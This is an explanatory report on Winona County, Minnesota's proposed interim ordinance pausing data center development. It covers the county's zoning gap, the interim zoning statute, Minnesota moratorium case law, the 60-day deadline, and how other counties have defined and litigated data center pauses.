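# The Winona County planning commission's recommendation to pause data center development

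## What the planning commission recommended and how the county got there

On 19 November 2026, the planning commission of Winona County, a largely rural county on the Mississippi River in southeast Minnesota, held a public hearing on a draft interim ordinance that would pause data center development while officials study its effects. The commission recommended that the draft go forward because the county's zoning ordinance, the permanent law that divides land into districts and sets the uses allowed in each, does not specifically address data centers. An interim ordinance is a temporary zoning law that freezes or restricts one kind of land use while a local government works out lasting rules for it. Officials and newspapers usually call the resulting pause a moratorium.

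The planning commission is an appointed advisory body, so its recommendation did not start a pause. Only the elected county board can turn the draft into law, and it was due to discuss the draft in December 2026. No company had proposed a data center in Winona County, so the vote did not block any project.

### Data centers and why they became a local question

A data center is a building or campus used mainly to house computers that store or process data. *Data centers*, a City of Minneapolis page for residents about the city's rewrite of its zoning rules, says these computers help the internet work. It attributes part of data centers' rapid growth to AI and notes that companies want to build them in rural areas as well as in cities and suburbs. Some of the computers train AI models, which can take very large numbers of machines at once, and others respond to requests from people using all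 kinds of software.

A data center can be as small as a closet or as large as a warehouse, according to McDowell News' *Commissioners OK 6-month data center moratorium*, a report on a North Carolina county that adopted its own pause. People object mainly to large data centers, especially hyperscale ones, the very large kind that cloud and AI companies use. A hyperscale data center often draws 100 megawatts (100 million watts) of electricity or more.

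A local government that wants to restrict large data centers therefore has to define them. Le Sueur County, southwest of Minneapolis, did so in the interim ordinance it passed in May 2026. As New Prague Times' *Le Sueur County passes moratorium on data centers* reports, the county applied its pause to facilities whose primary purpose is to store, manage or process digital data commercially for outside clients or tenants. The pause excludes technology space that is inside a business and serves only that business, so it would not cover a clinic's server room or a bank's back office.

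Minnesota communities have split over large data centers. MPR News' *Data centers in Minnesota*, a collection of reporting by the state's public radio network, describes residents who fear for their quality of life, their property values and the environment, and cities that compete for the investment and property tax revenue. A city council or county board decides first whether a data center can be built on a given site, and often its officials have never handled a project like it.

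The best-known dispute in Winona County's part of the state is in Pine Island, a small city near Rochester, west of the county. The developer Ryan Companies wants to build a hyperscale data center there on 482 acres. In December 2025 the city council was preparing to consider a zoning code written just for the site, along with recommendations on roads and sewers, according to MPR News' *Pine Island officials weigh next steps in a proposed hyperscale data center* (2025). Aubree Derksen, who lives within a mile of the site and helped found a group opposing the project, told MPR News she worried about its effects on health and the environment. Members of the group complained that the council had not taken the community's concerns into account. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, a nonprofit, later sued the city and Ryan Companies, arguing that the project's environmental review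 was inadequate. A judge agreed to halt construction until the case is decided, MPR News reports.

Pine Island wrote its rules with a developer already at the table. Winona County is trying to write its rules before one arrives.

### What the zoning ordinance covers and where the gap lies

Zoning is a Minnesota county's main power over what people build. Winona County has had a zoning ordinance since 1970, and the board adopted the present one in December 2010, well before the current wave of AI construction. Winona County (2023) lists its thirteen purposes, which include protecting agriculture, conserving groundwater and bluffs, minimizing pollution and promoting orderly development. The ordinance applies outside the county's cities, which do their own zoning.

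The county sorts land into seven basic districts, from agricultural land to general industry. Within a district, a landowner may carry on a permitted use as of right if it meets the district's standards. A conditional use needs a conditional use permit, which the county grants or refuses case by case. The ordinance also sets detailed standards for some uses, including livestock feedlots, wind turbines, solar arrays, recreational campgrounds, adult entertainment, swimming pools and outdoor wood-fired burners, but it has no section on data centers.

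That omission does not leave the county without any rule. Since 2013 the ordinance has contained a procedure for uses that no district lists. The planning director may allow an unlisted use, but only after making four findings:

- The use is equivalent in character to one or more uses that the district does allow, and involves no greater level of activity, population density, traffic, parking, dust, odor, noise or similar impacts.
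- It meets the purpose of the district.
- It is consistent with the county's comprehensive plan, the policy document that guides land use.
- No other district lists it as an allowable use.

The planning director may ask the county attorney's office for advice. An applicant or property owner who disagrees with the result may appeal to the board of adjustment, a separate five-member body that hears zoning appeals. Ross Dunsmoor, the current planning director, says the current rules would allow a data center in the general industry district.

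Given this procedure, the commission's reason for acting looks stronger than the phrase "does not specifically address" suggests. The first finding concerns how a new use compares with familiar ones, and the impacts it lists are those of factories, shops and truck yards. A large data center may produce little traffic, dust or odor once it is running. It differs in how much electricity and water it can use, and the list includes neither. A director might or might not count them as "similar impacts", and either reading would be open to argument. That uncertainty hardly matters for a small facility, but for a hyperscale campus, one official's initial comparison with ordinary industry would settle a question that other Minnesota communities have fought over for months.

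### Who decides what

Three parts of county government have a role in the draft, and their powers differ a good deal.

The planning director runs the planning department and answers to the county administrator. The director enforces the zoning ordinance, issues permits, publishes legal notices, researches and reports on applications and proposed amendments, and advises the other bodies on land use. Apart from making determinations like those just described, the director influences policy mostly through that research and advice.

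The planning commission holds hearings and makes recommendations. The Minnesota Legislature's *County Board's Planning Commission* lets a county board create a commission of five to eleven members, appointed by the board's chair. Winona County's has nine. One must also sit on the county board, and so has a vote when the board decides. At least five of the others must live outside the county's cities, and Winona County directs the chair to seek members with "a solid grounding in agriculture". State law also bars anyone who, in the two years before appointment, earned a substantial part of their income from developing land in the county for urban purposes. These rules favor people who live under county zoning over those who profit from changing it.

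State law lets the county board give the planning commission more authority, including the power to make final decisions on some conditional use permits. The Winona County board has kept that power for itself.

The county board makes the law. For an ordinary change to the zoning ordinance, it must first send the proposal to the planning commission, unless the commission began the matter itself, and it cannot act until the commission has reported back. The commission may recommend approval, disapproval or approval with changes. The board must consider this advice but need not follow it. It then holds its own hearing and may enact the change only by a majority of all its members, so an absent board member has the same effect as one who votes no.

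These bodies work together when a project needs a conditional use permit. The applicant files a site plan covering matters such as utilities, water supply, drainage and traffic, and takes the proposal to the town board of the township where the land lies, which can record its concerns and make a nonbinding recommendation. The commission then notifies every owner within a quarter mile or the ten nearest owners, whichever group is larger, and holds a public hearing. Before making a recommendation to the county board, it must find, among other things, that the use will not overburden roads, public facilities and utilities, and that it is compatible enough with its surroundings not to lower the value of existing properties. The commission has 30 days after the hearing to report, and the county board then has 14 days to act. The board can attach conditions on matters such as the size and height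 of buildings, screening, or how long the use may continue.

All of this must happen within the deadline state law sets for zoning decisions, known as the sixty-day law. With a permit, the county therefore judges one application on its merits, quickly, under standards it already has. An interim ordinance stops approvals for a whole class of use for a fixed time so that the county can decide what those standards should be. After its study, Winona County could make data centers a permitted use in some district, make them a conditional use with particular requirements, or amend its zoning ordinance in some other way.

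### From the September vote to the December discussion

Winona County considered pausing data center development after several other Minnesota governments had already acted. In February 2026 Eagan, a suburb of Saint Paul, adopted a one-year pause and may have been the first city in the state to do so, according to MPR News' *Eagan places 1-year pause on new data center developments* (2026). Eagan planned to spend the year studying data centers and cryptocurrency operations. Its mayor said the city needed to find out how a large data center in Minnesota would differ from one in Virginia or Georgia, which already have many.

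Counties followed in the spring. Wright County, northwest of Minneapolis, approved an emergency pause on 19 May that covered applications in its 18 townships. KRWC's *Wright County Board Approves Data Center Moratorium* reports that Commissioner Kirby Moynagh said the county needed a firm land-use plan before companies brought proposals. Le Sueur County's board unanimously passed a one-year pause a week later.

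The Winona County board took its first step in September 2026, when it voted unanimously to ask the planning commission to study data center development and consider a pause of up to one year. The county says the proposed temporary ban is meant to close a gap in its zoning. WXOW, a television station in nearby La Crosse, Wisconsin, covered the deliberations in *Winona County looks to close zoning gap on data center development*, and the Winona Post, a newspaper in the county seat, covered them in *County board considers temporary data center ban*.

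In September, the board voted to have the question studied and a pause considered, a smaller commitment than the word "ban" may suggest. A commissioner could vote for this without having decided to support the pause itself. Dunsmoor summarized both the possible benefits of data centers and the concerns about them.

The file name of the county's draft is dated 9 November 2026, ten days before the hearing. The county must give at least ten days' notice of a hearing on a change to the wording of its zoning rules, and it must publish that notice in the official newspaper and send it to every town and city in the county. The date does not establish when the county gave notice, but it does show that the text was new when the commission took it up.

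Two days before Winona County's hearing, Brown County in south-central Minnesota put a one-year pause on data centers into effect, which Winona County had not yet done. The pause began on Tuesday, 17 November, after a public hearing that morning, according to The Journal's *One year data center moratorium established* (2026). Robert Santaella, Brown County's planning and zoning director, said it applied only to unincorporated land and that cities in the county would have to adopt their own. David Preisler, a Le Sueur County commissioner, had likewise said in May that a city in his county could still have a data center if it wanted one.

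On 19 November the Winona County planning commission held its hearing and sent the draft to the county board with its recommendation. Under the ordinary procedure for zoning changes, the board must wait for that recommendation, then hold its own hearing, approve the draft by a majority of all its members and publish it in the official newspaper. State law treats interim ordinances separately and limits their use, but the board makes the decision under either procedure. Until it votes, the 2010 zoning ordinance, as amended, continues to govern any data center application the county receives.

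## What an interim ordinance is under Minnesota law

The Winona County board's power to pause data centers comes from section 394.34 of the Minnesota Statutes, *Interim Zoning*. The section dates from 1959 and is two sentences long. It leaves many questions open, and a developer's lawyer could contest most of its clauses.

### What section 394.34 requires

A county board can use the section only if the county is conducting studies, intends in good faith to conduct them within a reasonable time, or has held or is holding a hearing on a comprehensive plan or "official controls", or if a city may annex land that has no zoning. "Official controls" is the statutory term for zoning ordinances and similar rules. Winona County can point to its board's September 2026 vote to ask the planning commission to study data centers. The 19 November hearing helps less because it concerned the pause itself,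 and a developer could argue that the section refers to hearings on permanent rules.

The board must also act to protect "the public health, safety, and general welfare". This requirement is easy to meet because it is the stated purpose of every kind of zoning law. But the board must still base the pause on effects on people and land, not on a dislike of the industry.

The board may adopt the ordinance "as an emergency measure", and the ordinance must "classify and regulate uses and related matters as constitutes the emergency". The section does not define "emergency".

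Section 394.34 probably lets a county pause development entirely, since the state supreme court treated it in 1976 as giving counties the express power to adopt a moratorium that townships then lacked. But a developer could also challenge a pause based on the section's verbs. A county may "classify and regulate", whereas the law for cities and townships lets an interim ordinance "regulate, restrict, or prohibit" a use. The developer could add that lawmakers knew the difference, since the rest of the county zoning chapter, the Minnesota Legislature's *Planning, Development, Zoning* (2023), allows permanent controls to encourage, regulate or prohibit uses of land. On that reading, a county could attach temporary conditions to data centers but could not stop them.

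An interim ordinance may last one year from the day it takes effect, and the county board may renew it for one more year, for a maximum of two. The statute lists no grounds for renewal. In September the Winona County board asked for a pause of up to one year, so a second year would require a separate decision.

### How a pause differs from a ban, a denial and a city's interim ordinance

A permanent ban would be an ordinary change to the zoning ordinance, with no end date. It would also carry more legal risk. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), a law-firm article about disputes across the United States, says courts would almost certainly strike down an absolute ban on data centers as an illegal exclusion of a lawful land use. That prediction may be too strong for Minnesota, where Winona County's ban on silica sand mining survived a court challenge.

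A county makes law when it adopts an interim ordinance. When it denies a permit, it decides a single application and has to give its reasons in writing. Courts usually defer more to local officials when they make general rules than when they decide a single case.

Cities and townships adopt interim ordinances under section 462.355, *Adopt, Amend Comprehensive Plan; Interim Ordinance*. The Minnesota Legislature defines a "municipality" for that law as any city or town, so it doesn't cover counties. Eagan used section 462.355 for its pause, while Le Sueur County, like Winona County, must use section 394.34. The table compares the county statute with the 2023 edition of the city and township statute.

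| | County (section 394.34) | City or township (section 462.355) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning required | A study under way or intended in good faith, or a hearing held or in progress | A study under way or authorized, or a hearing held or scheduled |
| Emergency | The ordinance must be an "emergency measure" | No such requirement |
| Stated power | Classify and regulate uses | Regulate, restrict or prohibit uses |
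| First term | Up to one year | Up to one year |
| Extension | One further year, with no listed grounds | Only on listed grounds, after a hearing and written findings |
| Earlier applications | No provision | No extension of the 60-day deadline; no halt to a subdivision with preliminary approval |

A city council can adopt a pause more easily than a county board. It need not find an emergency, and section 462.355 requires a hearing before adoption only when the pause would affect livestock production or a housing proposal. Extending the pause is harder for a city. The council must hold a hearing between 15 and 30 days before the pause expires. It can then add up to 120 days if it is still waiting for a required state, federal or metropolitan review or another process required by law. It can add up to a year only if it had no comprehensive plan when it adopted the pause. A city that meets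 neither condition is limited to one year, while a county's pause can last up to two.

### How courts test a pause

Minnesota's supreme court has allowed pauses on development since 1976 if officials use the time to plan. The 1976 case involved Earle Almquist, who wanted to divide 82.5 of his 750 acres of farmland in Marshan Township, near Hastings, into 2.5-acre house lots. He met the township's planning commission and its board three times each between March and October 1972. When he then applied for a permit, the board adopted a six-month pause on development instead of ruling on his application. A trial judge held that Almquist had an absolute right to rely on the zoning in force when he applied.

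The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976). The majority held that a moratorium is valid if a local government adopts it in good faith and without discrimination, limits its duration, proceeds promptly with the study, and then adopts new zoning without delay. The majority counted two facts in the township's favor: three other developers had brought proposals at the same time, and the board members were laymen who needed professional planners. Justice Kelly dissented, finding ample evidence that the board had aimed the moratorium at Almquist.

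Marshan Township had no statute to rely on, so the court inferred the power from the general purposes of municipal planning law. The legislature enacted the first version of the city and township statute on the day of the decision.

In a later case, *Medical Services v. City of Savage* (1992), the Minnesota Court of Appeals considered how and when the city had acted and struck down its pause as an arbitrary attempt to stop a single project. The city council had known since at least 1989 that a company planned an infectious waste plant in Savage. On 13 June 1991 the council rejected a zoning change that would have made such plants a conditional use, and it ordered no further study. The company sued eleven days later. In August, after a closed session about the lawsuit, the council adopted the pause. The court also held that Savage's zoning already permitted the plant, so the company was entitled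 to a building permit once it met the city's standards.

In *Duncanson v. Board of Supervisors* (1996), the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld a pause in Danville Township, which had no zoning when Patrick and Kristin Duncanson proposed a feedlot for 4,800 hogs. The feedlot was the only project the pause was known to affect. The court noted that the township, unlike Savage, had acted in an open meeting about a month after learning of the feedlot and before the Duncansons sued, and that it had no rules for judging the proposal.

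The current test comes from a case brought by Pawn America, a pawnshop company. In July 2007 an official in St. Louis Park told the company's attorney that its paperwork was in order and that the city would issue its license when the shop was ready to open. Neighbors learned of the plan in September and objected. The mayor told the council to "figure out a way to say 'no'". The council then ordered a study and paused new pawnshops across the city. Staff finished the study in about two months, after reviewing the rules of 13 nearby cities and visiting pawnshops, and the city changed its zoning based on their 21-page report. The new rules did not allow a pawnshop on Pawn America's site.

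In *Pawn America Minnesota, LLC v. City of St. Louis Park* (2010), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the city's interim ordinance. Under that decision, a judge asks whether an interim ordinance is reasonably related to the planning process and to public health, safety and welfare, or is unreasonable, arbitrary or capricious. "Good faith" requires only that officials not act arbitrarily or capriciously. Hostility to one applicant did not invalidate the ordinance, because the pause also served a real study, but the justices warned that the result might have been different without the study.

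These cases suggest that an interim ordinance in Winona County would hold up in court as long as the county completes its study. The county asked for the study before anyone proposed a data center, so no company can say that the board singled it out. A later applicant might cite the planning director's view that current rules would allow a data center in the general industry district, and argue from the Savage case that the county owes it a permit. But St. Louis Park's staff had confirmed in writing that the pawnshop complied with the zoning code, and the company still lost. Neglecting the study would be a greater legal risk for the county. The Legal 500 article predicts that judges will closely scrutinize a government that lists tasks for a pause and then doesn't do them, because the pause begins to resemble a permanent ban.

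All four cases arose under municipal law and concerned cities or townships. A judge reviewing a county's pause would probably use their test, since the Minnesota Supreme Court applies the same basic standard of reasonableness to all zoning decisions. The judge would still have to decide what "emergency" means, a word the municipal statute does not contain.

### Can there be an emergency without an applicant?

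A developer could begin by arguing that an emergency, in ordinary usage, is something pressing, and that Winona County has no application, site or construction to stop. Its board raised the subject in September and expected to return to it in December, and officials would move faster in a crisis. If the lack of a data center section in the zoning ordinance were enough, a county could declare an emergency over any use it had not listed, and the word would not limit when a county could act.

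The county can reply that the rest of the section suggests interim ordinances are not only for sudden crises. The section permits one when land that has no zoning may be annexed, even if nothing is happening on that land, so the danger is the lack of rules. It also lets the ordinance run for a year and then for another, which would be strange if lawmakers had meant it only for such crises.

A second reply is that new standards would come too late for any data center already there. A data center built lawfully before the new rules would become a nonconformity, a use that may remain although the rules no longer allow it. State law forbids counties to eliminate most lawful uses by amortization, which means requiring a use to end after a fixed period. The Almquist majority accepted preventing nonconforming uses as a reason for a moratorium and quoted a federal judge who compared late zoning to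 "locking the stable after the horse is stolen".

The county seems to have the stronger argument, but the wording of the ordinance will matter. Wright County's board called its pause an emergency in May 2026, but that label alone would not persuade a judge looking for facts. Winona County's board could record why it thinks the danger is near: the Pine Island project is in the same part of the state, the county's existing ordinance doesn't address electricity or water, and state law would allow little time once a company applied.

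### Does the board have to hold a hearing first?

Pine County, in east-central Minnesota, voted for a data center pause in July 2026 and then scheduled a public hearing on it. The order matters because the Minnesota Legislature's *Ordinances; Enactment, Publication* (2025), section 375.51, requires a county board to hold a public hearing, with ten days' published notice, before it enacts any ordinance that adopts or amends an official control.

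A county that voted before giving notice and holding a hearing has some defenses. Section 375.51 applies "except as otherwise provided by law", and an emergency measure that had to wait for notice and a hearing might come too late to be useful. Section 394.34 contains no hearing requirement, and its second sentence calls the measure an "interim resolution", which suggests something less formal than an ordinance. In Duncanson, Danville Township had adopted its pause without notice, at a meeting where nobody had planned to vote on it, and the judges refused to read a notice requirement into the municipal statute.

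That precedent does not transfer easily to counties. The judges in Duncanson compared two municipal provisions and found a notice requirement in only one, but the notice rule in section 375.51 covers every county ordinance. An interim zoning ordinance also appears to be an official control. Relying on the word "resolution" would be risky because, according to the Legal 500 article, many courts have held that a government cannot suspend an ordinance by a lesser act such as a resolution.

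If Pine County's board meant its July vote to enact the pause, a developer would have a serious argument that the pause was void from the start, and a later hearing might not fix it. It would be safer for the board to publish notice, hold the hearing and vote again.

Winona County's planning commission held a hearing before any vote on the ordinance. State law allows a county board to assign many hearings to its planning commission, but not those that section 375.51 requires. The board should therefore hold its own hearing, with ten days' notice, before it adopts the pause. No application is pending, so the county appears to have time to do this.

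### What happens to an application filed before the pause

A company that learned of the draft could try to apply before the board voted. Section 15.99, the Minnesota Legislature's *Time Deadline for Agency Action*, would then require the county to approve or deny the written zoning request within 60 days. If the county failed to deny the request in time, the law would treat it as approved.

The 60-day period starts when the county receives a complete application with its fee. If information is missing, the county has 15 business days to tell the applicant in writing what it needs. Before the period ends, the county can add up to 60 days by sending the applicant written notice with its reasons. A longer extension needs the applicant's consent, unless state or federal law requires another step first, such as an environmental review.

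*"60-Day Rule" Deadline for Certain Agency Actions* (Griffin, 2022), written for the research department of the Minnesota House, explains that an interim ordinance does not extend these periods for an application received before the ordinance took effect. The municipal statute states that rule explicitly. Section 394.34 does not, but section 15.99 expressly covers counties and overrides conflicting laws, so Winona County could not safely assume it was allowed to wait. If a company filed a complete application on 10 December 2026 and the pause took effect on 1 January 2027, the county would have to decide by 8 February, or by 9 April if it used its full extension.

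Winona County could probably deny a pending data center application because of the pause, provided that it did so by the deadline and gave its reasons. In both Almquist and Pawn America, the supreme court allowed a pause to apply to a request that was already pending. If officials instead set the application aside until the study was finished, the county might approve the data center by default. Griffin notes that even then, an agency can approve a request only as far as other law gives it authority. The deadline also does not apply to building permits, so a company that needed nothing else from the county could not use it to force an answer.

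QLevr, a Florida-based developer, applied to build a 54,000-square-foot data center in Inver Grove Heights, a suburb south of Saint Paul. The center would draw about five megawatts. QLevr told the city that state law protected an application submitted before the vote on a pause, according to FOX 9's *Data center ban proposal paused by Inver Grove Heights City Council*. Its lawyers warned in May 2026 that the damages might exceed $150 million, according to CBS News' *Inver Grove Heights City Council OKs pause on data center development*.

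The Inver Grove Heights council voted 3-2 on 26 June to adopt a one-year pause and postponed its decision on QLevr's site plan. Residents had also petitioned the state for an environmental review, with more than 700 signatures, and the petition by itself delayed the project for up to 30 days, according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights approves one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026).

QLevr's claim went further than the text of the municipal statute. The statute preserves the deadline for earlier applications and protects subdivisions with preliminary approval, but it does not exempt every project that applied before the interim ordinance. QLevr's better argument was that it met every requirement of the existing ordinances, so the city had no legal ground to refuse it.

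QLevr sued in July. In September, before the legal argument was resolved, the council voted 3-1 to exempt the project, which allowed the city to settle, according to FOX 9's *Inver Grove Heights council grants data center exemption amid lawsuit*. The city's attorney had put the low estimate of its potential liability at $20 million, while its insurance covered only $1 million for such a claim, CBS News' *Inver Grove Heights City Council approves moratorium carve-out for proposed data center* reported. Council member Mary T'Kach, who cast the only vote against the exemption, thought the city might have won in court.

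A county board with a budget much smaller than a $20 million judgment would face the same financial risk. Winona County can avoid that risk by finishing its ordinance before anyone applies to build a data center, which is perhaps the strongest legal reason to act while there is no proposal.

### Lawsuits over a pause and claims for compensation

Companies have also challenged what pauses restrict. Eagan's interim ordinance bars new data centers that would be within 500 feet of homes or use more than 20 megawatts. Eagan Capital, which owns a data center in the city, sued on 15 June 2026. It argues that the power limit regulates electricity demand, a job that state law gives to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission, and that a data center's power use does not affect public health, safety or welfare. The city said it was confident in its position, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit filed against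 Eagan asks court to void city's data center moratorium*. It also pointed out that the company had installed cooling units without permits. The city sued over the units in November, as CBS News' *City of Eagan sues data center company Eagan Capital over "temporary chillers"* reported.

Eagan can reply that a megawatt limit does not set anyone's electricity supply and only separates large facilities from small ones, as a limit on floor area would. A county could avoid the dispute by defining data centers by their purpose, as Le Sueur County did, but a loosely worded definition could also cover a local business's server room.

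A county's pause can also lead to a federal lawsuit. Wright County once imposed a moratorium on landfill expansion shortly before a landfill company finished its environmental study, and during the delay the county banned waste handling on agricultural land. Waste360's *Verdict Vindicated* reports that a federal jury found the county's zoning decisions intentionally discriminated against interstate commerce, and that the trial court refused to set the verdict aside. The jury based its finding on the county's wish to protect its own landfill needs. A data center developer would need comparable evidence that Winona County was favoring local interests over outside ones.

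A landowner who cannot overturn a pause may still seek compensation. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and a rule that leaves land without any use can count as a taking. Temporary pauses seldom fit that description, because the land regains its uses when the pause ends. In Woodbury Place Partners v. City of Woodbury (1992), the Minnesota Court of Appeals declined to treat a two-year pause as an automatic taking. The US Supreme Court took the same approach in Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), which concerned pauses around Lake Tahoe that totaled 32 months. Under that approach, courts decide each case by weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The majority also said that pauses of more than a year might deserve special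 skepticism. If Winona County renewed its ordinance for a second year, it would want to document why the first had not been enough.

Under Almquist, a landowner who shows "substantial prejudice" from a pause can also win either an exemption or damages. This standard is hard to meet, and the $3,000 that Almquist had spent, mostly on surveying, was not enough. In an earlier case against Itasca County, an owner had put about $80,000 into a planned $275,000 resort, which was not enough either. A data center company could come much closer, since it may commit large sums to land, engineering and utility agreements before construction begins.

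The few lawsuits so far have had mixed results. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) reports that Hill County, Texas, repealed its pause after RCM Hill sued in federal court. The company had rights to buy 800 acres there and claimed that the pause had made those rights worthless. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's challenge, partly because the company had been inconsistent about what property interest it was asserting, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal left the developer free to sue again. A company would have trouble claiming surprise if it bought land in Winona County after the board's September vote, and it would have no property to sue over if it had bought nothing.

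## Which land and which facilities the pause would reach

Winona County's pause could stop a data center only on land where the county controls zoning, and only if the project met the ordinance's definition of a data center. Ross Dunsmoor, the planning director, has said that the current rules would allow data centers only in general industry districts, and that the county controls just one, in New Hartford Township in the county's southeast.

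### Where the current rules would allow a data center

The planning commission recommended the pause because the zoning ordinance does not specifically address data centers. Dunsmoor's statement does not necessarily contradict that reason, because a zoning ordinance can allow a use without naming it.

Winona County prohibits any building or use of land that does not conform to its zoning ordinance, so data centers are not legal everywhere just because the ordinance has no section on them. A developer would have to show that a data center fits a broader category listed in the ordinance, or persuade the planning director to make the four findings for unlisted uses.

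A data center might fit two categories in the general industry district. One is warehousing, and the other covers any "processing, cleaning, servicing, testing, repair or storage of materials, goods or products" that the ordinance does not list as conditional or prohibited, provided the industry meets the district's standards. A data center stores and processes data, but that clause was probably meant for physical things.

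Menomonie, in western Wisconsin, removed a similar doubt from its rules. Its council amended the definition of "warehousing" to exclude data centers about three months after the mayor halted a $1.6 billion project, according to WPR's *Wisconsin cities regulating data centers as lawmakers consider statewide rules*. The amendment suggests that the earlier definition could be read to include them.

If a data center fits one of the general industry categories, Dunsmoor's "only" follows from the ordinance, because the director cannot approve an unlisted use in one district when another district already lists it. If it does not fit, the director would have to compare it with the listed uses of each district, with a less predictable result. In the agricultural district, for example, the county can grant a conditional use permit for "other uses similar to those listed", and the list includes airports,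 landfills, commercial grain storage and cell towers with their equipment sheds. A developer could argue that a data center resembles some of these, although a large campus would fit poorly with the district's purpose of protecting working farmland. The county's small unincorporated communities have their own district, which allows limited manufacturing by permit but prohibits heavy industry that would increase demand for urban services.

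The ordinance therefore lacks standards for data centers more than it lacks a way to permit them. If a data center counts as a permitted use in the general industry district, county staff could approve it without a county board vote. The building could be at most 35 feet tall and cover at most half of its lot. The developer would have to plant a 40-foot green strip in front and connect the site directly to a major road. None of these rules would address how much electricity the data center used.

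The county board would probably still get a vote on parts of a large project. The county requires a conditional use permit to move more than 1,000 cubic yards of earth, enough to cover one acre about seven inches deep. Almost any data center campus would exceed that. The county also requires a permit for power lines above 35 kilovolts and for any industry that creates excessive noise, odor or air pollution. But an earthmoving permit is an awkward way to decide whether a data center belongs on a site.

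A developer who owns land, or has a contractual interest in it, could also propose an amendment to the county's zoning text or map, for instance to rezone farmland as a general industry district. My Radio Works' *Commissioners uphold planning board decision on data center CUPs* reports on a similar request in Nobles County, in southwestern Minnesota. Commissioners there voted 3-2 to follow their planning commission's advice and reject a proposal to add data centers to the 19 conditional uses in the county's agricultural preservation district. Winona County's board could refuse such a request without a pause, so the pause would make the most difference on land already zoned for general industry.

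### Who controls zoning in Winona County

The county's zoning ordinance applies only outside city limits. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Winona County*, an index of local maps, lists about a dozen cities, including Winona, Goodview, Lewiston and St. Charles. Each can decide whether to allow data centers on its industrial land, whatever the county does. The county zoning chapter of Minnesota law lets a county zone land inside a city only at the city's request, and the city can take back that authority at any time. Land that the state or federal government owns or leases is also exempt from county zoning.

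Townships have less independence. Section 394.33 lets a township write its own zoning, but once the county has adopted zoning rules, the township may not enforce rules that are inconsistent with the county's or less restrictive. An older copy of the section from the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes is headed *County Prevails Over Town Unless Town More Restrictive*. Counsel Stack's *Town Powers* (2026) shows that the heading is now shorter but the section opens with the same words. A guide to local control from the Land Stewardship Project, a farm group, explains that a township's rules must be at least as strict as the county's.

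Wilson Township is one Winona County township that does its own zoning. Its board adopted the current ordinance in December 2020 under the same state law that cities use (Wilson Township, 2020). As more townships do this, the county zones less land directly, which is why Dunsmoor counts a single general industry zone.

Other counties have found that their pauses cover much less than the whole county. In Wright County, the best-known proposals were in the city of Monticello. Andrew Sopher, a Monticello homeowner who opposed them, pointed out that the county's pause would apply only to township land, according to FOX 9's *Data center moratorium considered in Wright County as Monticello residents push back*.

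Some pauses in Wisconsin reach only a few places because towns there can opt out of county zoning. WHBY, a Wisconsin radio station, reports that Winnebago County's 12-month pause covers four towns. Lin (2026) reports in *Brown County drops data center moratorium proposal* that a Brown County committee unanimously declined to take up a pause because the county has no authority over local zoning. Winona County is better placed than either because Minnesota townships cannot simply opt out of the county's minimum standards.

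### How annexation takes land out of the county's reach

A city can annex township land, which then falls under the city's zoning instead of the county's. A developer may want annexation even without a pause, because a large data center may need city water and sewer service.

Cannon Falls, a small city between the Twin Cities and Rochester, annexed more than 240 acres of Randolph Township so that a private developer, Tract, could build a data center. Tract planned to sell the site to another company, so the city was negotiating without knowing who would eventually own the data center, according to *The Data Says* (Altendorf, 2025), a column by a state representative from the area. Altendorf also wrote that city and township governments were making all the important decisions and that the projects were too far along for anything she could propose in the legislature to affect them.

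Salix, Iowa, a city of about 300 people, annexed about 900 acres of farmland in April 2026. In June the utility MidAmerican Energy confirmed that the site might become a data center, but it was still looking for a customer to buy and develop the land. Woodbury County, which surrounds Salix, then adopted a one-year pause by a 5-0 vote, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Woodbury County approves 1-year moratorium on data centers* (2026). Matthew Ung, a county supervisor, described the Woodbury pause and those in two neighboring counties as a response to "what one city did". He acknowledged that the Woodbury pause could not affect land inside a city, and MidAmerican said the same.

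After annexing the land, Salix still had to rezone it before a data center could be approved, so opponents had another chance to object. But they had to take their objections to the council of a very small city, and people who live across the road from annexed land, outside the city limits, cannot vote for that council.

A stronger interim ordinance would do little about this. Minnesota's interim zoning law lists annexation as a reason for a county to act, but only on land that has no zoning, and Winona County has had zoning since 1970. The county could instead ask its cities to adopt their own pauses. Patrick Miles, who chairs the board of Dane County, Wisconsin, asked the same of the cities, villages and self-zoned towns that his county's pause did not cover.

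### Which facilities would count as data centers

Counties that have paused data centers define them by customer, by size or by purpose. Each definition leaves out some facilities that people worry about or includes some that nobody meant to stop.

Le Sueur County's definition covers only facilities that handle data commercially "for external clients or tenants", as quoted in the New Prague Times. This protects ordinary businesses, but it could also exempt some of the largest technology companies. Meta, for example, runs data centers mainly for its own products and could argue that a campus in Le Sueur County had no outside clients or tenants. The county could answer that it wrote its exclusion for technology space inside another business, not for a campus that is almost entirely technology space. A judge might agree, but clearer wording would avoid the question.

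Dane County, which includes Madison, limited its 18-month pause by size. A committee narrowed it to hyperscale data centers, which Dane County (2026) defines as facilities with at least 5,000 servers and at least 10,000 square feet of floor space. Miles said the pause was not aimed at a business needing a much smaller data center for its own work, according to In Business Madison's *Dane County Board approves data center moratorium*. He also said it would apply in 26 towns, while six others had adopted their own zoning.

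The number of servers is a poor guide to a data center's power use. An ordinary server might draw half a kilowatt, so 5,000 of them would use about 2.5 megawatts before cooling. A server with eight AI chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a company could run 4,999 of them, using about 50 megawatts, and stay below Dane County's 5,000-server threshold. The definition could therefore cover a modest conventional data center and miss an AI data center that uses 20 times as much electricity.

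Oneida County, in northern Wisconsin, defined data centers by purpose and set no minimum size. According to *Oneida County passes one-year data center moratorium* (Thoresen, 2026), the county's pause covers any facility, or "a portion of a facility", that exists mainly to hold computers and the equipment that keeps them running. The pause applies regardless of who owns the computers or whose data they process. This definition is the hardest of the three to evade, but the words "a portion of a facility" could make a locked room full of servers count as a data center.

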